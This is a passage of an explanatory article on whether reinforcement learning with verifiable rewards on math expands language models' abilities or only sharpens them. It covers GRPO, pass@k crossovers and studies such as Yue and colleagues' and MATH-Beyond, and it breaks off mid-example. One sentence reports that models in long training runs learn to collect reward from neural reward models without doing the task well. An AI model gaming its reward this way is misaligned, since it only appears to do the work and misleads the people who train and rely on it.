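# Does reinforcement learning on math teach language models anything new? Spurious rewards and the pass@k debate

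## How reinforcement learning on math works and how it is scored

Reinforcement learning on math problems whose answers a program can check raises language models' scores on math benchmarks, often by a wide margin. A higher score could mean that the model has gained a new ability, or only that it has become more reliable at what it could already do.

The dispute took its present form when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that, given enough attempts at each problem, models solved more problems before the training than after it. One view is that the training only sharpens the model, meaning that it shifts probability towards answers the model could already produce and adds no new ones. The opposing view is that it expands what the model can do, meaning that the trained model solves, within a stated number of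 attempts, problems that the earlier model does not solve in that many. If the training only sharpens, then earlier training limits which problems the model can solve, and more of the same reinforcement learning will not raise that limit.

### What a model does when it answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. It therefore has a success rate on each problem, which may be 0.9, 0.02 or one in a million, and describing it as able or unable to solve the problem is slightly misleading.

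A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 roughly 0.67 and 0.33. Low temperatures therefore make the model repeat its most likely answer, while high ones make less likely answers more common.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and most people call the resulting model a base model. In this debate, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, which is usually a pretrained model but sometimes one that has had further training. For instance, Yue and colleagues started from purely pretrained models in their math experiments but from instruction-tuned models (which have extra training in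 following requests) in their code experiments, because most open work on code starts from those.

A model of this kind writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes instructions for the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program can then find the answer without understanding the reasoning.

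### One step of training

The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project that trained models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored each answer with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one. The Tülu team gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's researchers also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen that models in long training runs learn to collect reward from them without doing the task well.

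A training step goes as follows.

1. For each problem in a batch, the current model samples a group of complete answers. Each one is a rollout.
2. The verifier checks the final answer of every rollout and gives a reward, say 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse than its group's average the rollout did.
4. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantage less likely. The next step starts again with the changed model.

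DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question at temperature 1. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by a bad argument earns the full reward. A sound solution may earn none if its answer is in a notation the verifier doesn't recognize. To reduce the number of correct answers rejected this way, *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite the training problems so that every answer was an integer.

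### The advantage, and the groups that teach nothing

Most of this research computes advantages with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it grew out of, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a further network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO drops that network and measures each rollout against the others for the same problem:

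advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take a group of 8 rollouts of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two pushes up and the six pushes down sum to zero. (The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by 7 in place of 8 inside it gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

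An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. DAPO rewarded correct answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1. For the group above, this gives exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread cancels any shift or change of scale.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct rollout a larger advantage when correct rollouts are rare. If 4 rollouts out of 8 are correct, each of the 4 gets +1, whereas a single correct rollout out of 8 gets about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect of this division as a bias towards problems that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a mistaken step on the way to a correct answer becomes more likely along with the good steps.

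Now suppose all 8 rollouts are wrong. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All 8 advantages are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem at that step. The same happens when all 8 rollouts are correct.

Such groups are common on hard problems. If the model's success rate on a problem is 0.02, a group of 16 rollouts contains no correct one about 72% of the time, and at a success rate of 0.001 this happens over 98% of the time. Some developers remove these problems before training. Alibaba's Qwen team sampled 8 answers to each candidate problem and kept only the problems with 2 to 5 correct answers, according to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They dropped problems with fewer than 2 because, they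 said, the model lacked the basic capability to learn from them. Their stated aim was to make the model consistently correct where it could already produce a correct response, which is close to a definition of sharpening. The DAPO team instead filtered during training, discarding every group whose answers were all correct or all wrong and sampling more problems until the batch was full. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends this method for math but notes that the discarded problems still use up rollouts.

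The reward can favour a correct solution only if one appears in the model's own samples, which is a reason to suspect that RLVR can only sharpen abilities the model already has. But this does not settle the matter. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on problems it sometimes solves may raise its success rate on those it never solves. Each step also draws new samples from the changed model, so a problem that yields no correct rollout at step 100 may yield one at step 5,000.

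### Clipping and entropy

The update does not simply push as hard as the advantage suggests. For each token, GRPO maximises the smaller of two quantities,

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where the ratio is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model produced the rollout, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer edge of the band. The full objective averages this over tokens and rollouts, and many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The clipping rule comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who suggested an ε of 0.2. They had good reason to want a brake of some kind. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 0 stood for random behaviour and 1 for the best result, the method averaged 0.82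 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty at all.

With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a good rollout increases the objective until the probability is 20% above where it started, and raising it further adds nothing. For a token from a bad rollout, lowering the probability increases the objective until it is 20% below where it started. Because the rule takes the smaller of the two quantities, clipping can only remove a gain. If a good token has become less likely, the full incentive to restore it remains. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive and not the ratio itself, so an update can still move a probability beyond the 20% limit.

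Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio equals 1. It matters because trainers usually make several updates from each batch of rollouts. The DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO runs both made 16. The original DeepSeekMath run made only one, so clipping had no effect. DeepSeek-R1's first stage used an ε of 10, so a token could become eleven times as likely before the limit applied. The term "GRPO" may therefore refer to rather different training in different papers.

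The band treats common and rare tokens unequally, and the DAPO team gave a simple example. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can profit from growing to 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 could in principle profit up to 1.08, which no probability can reach, so it is free to grow to 0.999. (Some researchers have used this asymmetry to explain why even random rewards can raise scores.)

The model's answers become less varied. Variety is usually measured by entropy, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as the average, over the answers the model might give, of minus the logarithm of each answer's probability. A model that splits its answers evenly between two solutions has an entropy of about 0.69, while one that gives the first solution 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06. In the DAPO team's early runs, entropy fell quickly, and in some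 groups the sampled answers became nearly identical. The team raised the upper edge of the band from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower edge unchanged, which kept the answers more varied.

These details have a large effect on scores. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO reports 30% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO and 50% with all its changes. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from adding the filter on unanimous groups. Failing to find new abilities after training with one recipe is therefore only weak evidence that another recipe would not produce them.

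### The tests and the models

A handful of benchmarks recur throughout this research.

- **MATH-500** is a set of 500 competition-style problems that OpenAI researchers drew at random from the test portion of a larger dataset, MATH, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).
- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students with integer answers. *Step-KTO* (2025) gives the size of the 2024 set as 30 problems.
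- **Minerva** is a set of undergraduate-level questions in science and mathematics that Google researchers assembled to test a model of that name.
- **OlympiadBench**, from *OlympiadBench* (2024), collects olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese.

AIME is so small that one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, which makes single runs noisy. DAPO therefore ran the whole set 32 times and reported the average.

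Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose family of models from Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-Math is a set of specialised versions with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Yang and colleagues made the specialised versions by training Qwen2.5 further on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, including exam questions and many question-and-answer pairs written by an earlier Qwen model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.4% on MATH before any reinforcement learning, so a "base" model here can already be good at exam problems. Llama is Meta's family of general models. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the weights, so researchers can look up what the model was trained on.

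Most of the published evidence comes from open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Comparing a model before and after training requires both sets of weights and a great many samples, which take less compute to generate with a small model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result, lists many projects that start from a Qwen2.5 model or from a Qwen model further trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) also uses public models in this size range. Leading companies' commercial models are larger and have had far more training, so results from the small models may not carry over to them.

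### Counting many attempts

Ordinary accuracy gives each model one attempt per problem. Pass@k gives it k attempts and counts the problem as solved if at least one of them is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Pass@1 is plain accuracy. When k is large, researchers treat the score as a measure of coverage, meaning the share of problems that the model solves at least once within that many attempts (Yue and colleagues call it the reasoning boundary), although a correct final number among hundreds of tries can also be a lucky guess.

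Nobody knows p exactly, so the score has to come from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that has since become standard. Sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 samples, 1 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 126 / 252, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed rate of 0.1 and put it into the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41. The shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator is correct on average for any k up to n.

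When Chen, Tworek and their co-authors tested Codex, an early code-writing model, it solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because many attempts help little if they are all alike. A pass@k comparison therefore depends on the temperature, which Yue and colleagues set to 0.6 for both base and trained models.

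A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base model solves the first problem with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
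| 100 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

With one attempt, the trained model scores far higher. The base model overtakes it by the fourth attempt, and at a hundred the gap is wide, because the base model has almost certainly solved the first problem and has an 87% chance of having solved the second, on which the trained model has less than a 10% chance. This pattern, a lead at small k that becomes a deficit at larger k, is called a crossover. The trained model has not strictly lost the ability to solve the second problem, and with ten thousand attempts the two scores would be practically equal, so whether a model "can solve" a problem here depends on the number of attempts.

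The pass@100 result reverses if the base model's success rate on the second problem is one in 100,000 and training raises it to 0.02, while the rate on the first problem still rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Pass@1 then rises from 0.25 to 0.46, almost the same improvement as in the table, but pass@100 also rises, from 0.50 to 0.93. The trained model can now usually solve the second problem within a hundred attempts, which the base model would almost never have done.

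## The view that training only sharpens the base model

This view is older than the name RLVR. *DeepSeekMath*, the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k and on majority voting, in which the model answers a problem k times and its most common answer counts as the final one. After reinforcement learning, correct answers won the vote more often, but pass@k did not rise, meaning the model did not find correct answers to more problems within k attempts. The paper attributed the gain to promoting correct responses that were already among the model's top few, "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

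That observation was based on one instruction-tuned model and two benchmarks. Yue and colleagues tested it across many models. Their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The crossover, model by model

For math, Yue and colleagues mostly used trained models that other groups had released, and compared each with its own base model. The main set came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which ran GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B and on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. SimpleRL-Zoo trained the models on problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME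 2024 and AMC 2023 (another American school contest).

Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The authors used a temperature of 0.6 and a "top-p" of 0.95, so at each step the software sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. They drew 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the two small contest sets. On OlympiadBench they drew 128 per problem from the Qwen models and 1,024 from the weaker Llama model.

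Yue and colleagues also left worked examples out of the prompts, so that the base model could not pick up any reasoning from them, and gave both models the same prompt. Researchers usually show a base model a few solved problems first, because without them it often rambles or ignores the required format. Omitting them handicaps the base model, so some of the trained model's lead at k = 1 may come from having learned to answer in the right format. At large k, however, the base models overtook the trained ones despite this handicap, which biased the comparison against the paper's conclusion.

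The base models overtook their trained versions in every model family and on every math benchmark, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k increased.

Code and visual problems showed the same pattern. The code result is useful because passing a set of tests by luck is much harder than guessing the right integer. For math, the authors read some of the reasoning themselves to check for lucky guesses. A small replication, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), trained two Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose, but pass@k at large k did not.

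### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A crossover shows that the trained model solves fewer problems in total at large k, but it doesn't show which problems the model solves or how it solves them. Yue and colleagues ran three further analyses.

They first sorted the Minerva problems by success rate before and after training. For Qwen2.5-7B, training left fewer problems with low success rates such as 0.1 or 0.2 and many more near 1.0, but it also increased the number with a success rate of exactly 0. The average therefore rose because the trained model almost always solved some problems that the base model solved only occasionally, even though it no longer solved some others in that number of attempts.

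On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not.

The remaining analysis tested whether the trained model reaches its answers through new reasoning. The authors used perplexity, which measures how likely a model is to write a given text. Computing it means averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, then raising e to that average. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1/0.8, or 1.25, on that text, and one that gives every token 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means the text is more typical of the model.

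Researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version, then computed the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. The trained model's answers therefore resembled ones the base model often writes, as we would expect if training only sharpens it.

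The perplexity analysis is the weakest of the three. Its main comparison used only two AIME problems, chosen at random. Perplexity is also an average over all the tokens in an answer, so it can hide a decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1.4%. An answer that introduces a new idea in a few unlikely words and then continues with routine algebra would have almost the same perplexity as an ordinary answer. The problem lists are better evidence, but they record only whether a model got the answer, not how.

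### Distillation as a comparison

Distillation trains a model to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model, called the teacher. It can raise pass@k even at large k, which suggests that the crossover seen after reinforcement learning is not just an artifact of the measure. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve lay well above the base model's at both small and large k. Oat-Zero, which started from the same Qwen model but used reinforcement learning, showed the usual crossover. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in new patterns of reasoning from the teacher, while RLVR uses only the model's own samples.

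The two models had very different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the method. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more even comparison, between two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same dataset. One was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given solutions, and the other with reinforcement learning, using the DAPO method. Each model was then tested on six benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem. Fine-tuning never reduced the number of problems solved, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four benchmarks and raised it on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, against 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts it solved 55.2%, against 66.9% for the fine-tuned model and 63.2% for the base model. So the same starting model could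 have learned to solve more problems from the same data than it did through reinforcement learning.

### Other algorithms and longer training

To test whether GRPO is a poor algorithm or the released models had the wrong settings, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and kept 821 more for testing.

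They scored each algorithm by its sampling efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model solved as many problems on the first attempt as the base model solves in 256. On the 821 test problems, the base model reached 69.1% at k = 256 and the trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1% at k = 1, so all six gaps were above 40 points. On the easier MATH-500, they were about 21 to 23 points. They take this as a sign that current algorithms are far from making full use of what the base model can already do, let alone going beyond it. But they are treating the base model's pass@256 as the upper limit for the trained models, which is the point in dispute, and any lucky guesses among the 256 attempts inflate that figure.

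The same results contain a detail that favours the algorithms. On the test problems, the six trained models had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%, so three of them slightly exceeded the base model. On MATH-500 all six did, by a point or so at most. Coverage had barely changed at this stage. A clear loss appeared only when the authors kept the GRPO run going:

| GRPO training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
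|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only about 3 points over the same period, and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Most of the later improvement in pass@1 therefore did not carry over to new problems. The model may have been adapting to the 2,000 training problems because there were too few for a run of this length. If so, part of the lost coverage comes from repeating a small training set, and more varied problems might reduce the loss.

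Three changes to the set-up did not remove the crossover. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k a little at large k, although limited compute kept this training to 220 steps. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The authors also tested whether the trained model falls behind only because its answers are less varied, by raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023 this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Less varied word choice therefore explains some of the loss, but not all of it.

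All of these models are small. Yue and colleagues later added a preliminary experiment with a larger model, Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral that was close to the frontier in mid-2025. It was a good choice because, according to *Magistral* (2025), the company trained it from Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning alone, without solutions distilled from earlier reasoning models. Yue and colleagues report that their conclusion held here too, though this is only one pair of models.

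### Tests with room to improve

Popular benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring expansion because a base model given enough attempts solves nearly all of their problems. A trained model then has almost no new problems to solve, though it can still fail many that the base model solved. In the experiments above, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, which left 19 problems on which expansion could show. Wu and colleagues gave a small distilled model 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, and it solved 93.3%, or all but two.

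Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a test set to get around this. They wanted ordinary high-school competition problems that popular open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with 1,024 attempts. They started with 53,682 problems from two public training sets and narrowed them down as follows.

1. They kept only self-contained problems with integer answers and removed multiple-choice questions, which left 34,515. This was to prevent the checking program from marking correct answers wrong. They had found seven ways in which common checkers do so, such as reading only one of two valid answers.
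2. They dropped every problem that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest.
3. They kept a problem only if at least one of two much stronger OpenAI models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, reproduced the listed answer within two attempts. This guards against problems that look impossible only because the answer key is wrong.
4. They removed any problem that also appears in the standard benchmarks. By this point 184 remained.
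5. They gave 21 open models 1,024 attempts at each one.

The full benchmark consists of 181 problems, each of which at least one of the 21 models failed to solve. All 11 base models failed on a core of 41. The full set is not especially hard for people, judging by GPT-5's estimates of human difficulty, which had a median of 4 out of 10.

To measure expansion, Mayilvahanan and colleagues took the problems that a base model had failed and counted how many its trained version solved within 1,024 attempts. Three of the reinforcement-learning models started from the same distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters, which had failed 115 problems. DeepScaleR solved 6 of those (5%), the first version of Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning solved 9 (8%), and the second version, which had more training, solved 11 (10%). Skywork-OR1-7B did best of the reinforcement-learning models, solving 21 of the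 99 problems that its own base model had failed (21%). Its developers had used a higher temperature and adjusted the training to keep entropy up, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that this wider search helped. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which learned from a stronger teacher's long solutions, solved 59% and 66% of their base models' failed problems. The researchers warn that the training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

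These results fit a moderate version of the sharpening view better than a strict one. If training could add nothing, the rates should be close to zero, but they reach 21%. Some of the apparent expansion is probably luck, however. A base model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. The problem would then enter the test as "unsolved", even though the same model would have a 40% chance of solving it in a second round of 1,024 attempts. Running each base model again would show how much of the 5% to 21% is due to luck.

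A later study of more models, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), compares twenty released pairs of base and trained models. In each pair, the base model already wrote long chains of thought before it was trained on competition math. The study supplements MATH-500 with 276 recent contest problems that leave more room for improvement. It also uses 671 physics problems, without first discarding those that a base model never solves, to test whether training extends a model's reach outside math. Its subtitle summarizes the results as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach". The "finishing" gain is easy to misread in pass@k comparisons because a model that reasons at length may run out of its allowed tokens before it gives an answer, and training can teach it to stop in time.

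### Problems gained and problems lost

A pass@k score shows only the net change, so a model that gains ten problems and loses ten others gets the same score as before. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted individual problems into four groups: those solved by both models, only by the trained model (gained), only by the base model (lost), or by neither. The comparisons covered math, code, science, logic puzzles and factual questions. The models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at most of the math problems, and between 1,024 and 16,384 at the others.

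| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. ProRL, in the first row, is the Nvidia project that produced the Nemotron-Research-Reasoning models in the MATH-Beyond test. Its developers had presented it as evidence that long training expands what a model can solve. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, so these counts come partly from ProRL's own developers.

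The problems that both models solve are by far the largest group, and training can help greatly with them. On a hard graph-coloring task, an early version of ProRL answered 96% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, against 12% for its base model. With 2,048 attempts, both models reached 100%. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved 30% of the questions and the base model 40%. On three puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried.

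The raw counts make the imbalance look somewhat worse than it is. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had solved 2,563 problems and failed 841, so it had three times as many to lose as to gain. As a share of what was available, ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. On math alone it lost 62 of 1,411 (4.4%) and gained 9 of 136 (6.6%). A loss of coverage is still a loss, but the figures do not suggest that gaining a problem is a freak event. Chance also plays a part, because a problem that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may count as solved in one round of sampling and unsolved in the next. That alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses. It cannot easily explain 175 against 48, but it could explain 23 against 16. (Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* takes up this statistical question.)

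Wu and colleagues also followed one model through training, with 256 attempts per problem. After 30 steps, it solved 13 OlympiadBench problems that it hadn't solved before training, but no longer solved 22 that it had. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61 relative to the start, and its pass@256 had dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%. On Minerva and AIME 2025, coverage rose above its starting level partway through training and then fell below it. Comparing only the final model with the base model would miss these temporary gains.

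### What its holders claim

Yue and colleagues explain the limit by contrasting language models with game-playing programs. They give AlphaGo as an example of reinforcement learning discovering new strategies, since the Go program's 37th move in one famous game followed a strategy it had found for itself. Programs of this family can start from random play and still improve, because the game is small enough to explore. In their conference talk, Yue and colleagues put the number of possible sequences at about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for a language model's answers. A language model that began with random strings would practically never earn a reward, so it has to begin with what it learned in pretraining. That starting point also narrows the search, because samples that stray far from the base model's usual output are mostly nonsense and earn nothing. Training therefore mainly reinforces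 the kinds of solutions the base model already writes.

The argument depends on how the model explores and how often it gets feedback, and both can change. The authors therefore limit their conclusion to current RLVR, and in the talk they narrow it to the open-source community. They call the method highly useful in practice, since a model that is right the first time is more useful to most users than one that is right once in 256 attempts. They leave open whether much larger training runs would eventually overtake the base model. They list several possible ways forward: larger and more varied training data, better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps, and agents that work with tools over many turns.

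Some of their wording is stronger than their data. In the abstract, they describe the trained models' abilities as "bounded by the base model", yet their list of programming problems includes one that only the trained model solved. They are more exact in the talk, where they refer to "very few" such problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the base models may be able to learn the missing solutions, as the distilled models did, but that current reinforcement learning fails to find them without a teacher. Wu and colleagues became more cautious when they revised their paper, changing the subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

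## Why favouring common solutions can cost rare ones

RLVR rewards only correct answers, yet a trained model can be less likely than its base model to solve some problems. The usual explanation is that an ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and that because all problems share one set of weights, improving on many problems can make the model worse at a few.

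### The ideal update

Take a single problem. Write q(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Many training recipes aim to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, so β sets the cost of leaving the base model behind.

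At the best π, no small transfer of probability from one answer to another can raise the total. Adding a little probability to answer y changes the total in proportion to r(y) − β log(π(y)/q(y)), apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum this quantity must therefore be equal for all answers, and solving for π gives

π(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Researchers call this an exponential tilt, and 1/β is its strength. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, credit the result to a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

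With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 9, a success rate of 0.1 rises to 0.5, and one of 0.001 to about 0.009. An answer with probability zero stays at zero however strong the tilt.

The ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. It therefore doesn't favour common solutions over rare ones, because their relative probabilities stay the same. Wu and colleagues prove that, on a single problem, this update cannot lower pass@k for any k.

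Real training works from samples, which favours common solutions. Suppose a problem has a common correct solution with probability 0.2 and a rare one with probability 0.001. A group of 16 rollouts contains the common solution 97% of the time and the rare one less than 2% of the time. Most updates therefore raise the probability of only the common solution, which lowers that of the rare one. The model still solves the problem, but in fewer ways, which matters if another problem needs the rare method.

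### The support argument

A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. A tilt multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays there, and the trained model's support must lie inside the base model's. If every correct solution to a problem is outside the base model's support, no amount of this training will produce one. This is the strict form of the "leash" in the title of Wu and colleagues' paper.

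Taken literally, the argument rules out almost nothing. A language model's last step, the softmax function, turns the scores for all tokens into probabilities above zero, so every finite string has some chance of appearing. (Sampling rules such as top-p are an exception, because they set the least likely tokens to exactly zero.) A 500-token solution in which every token has probability 0.5 is in the support, but its probability is about 3 in 10^151, so in practice it will never be sampled.

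Wu and colleagues accept this point and measure coverage within a finite number of attempts instead. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

In this practical form, the argument does not rule out expansion. A tilt that multiplies the odds by 1,000 would raise a success rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, so a few hundred attempts would probably solve the problem. Training can still reinforce only what it samples, unless it can learn in some other way from problems with no successes. The support argument therefore explains why gains might be rare, but not why a model would lose the ability to solve problems it could solve before.

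### When problems share strategies

Favouring common solutions can make rare ones less likely only if the problems compete, meaning that a strategy that works on some fails on others. For example, a model might have two strategies for a benchmark of 10 problems. Strategy A always solves 7 of the problems and never the other 3, while strategy B always solves those 3 and never the 7. If the base model uses A on 60% of its attempts at every problem and B on the other 40%, its pass@1 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

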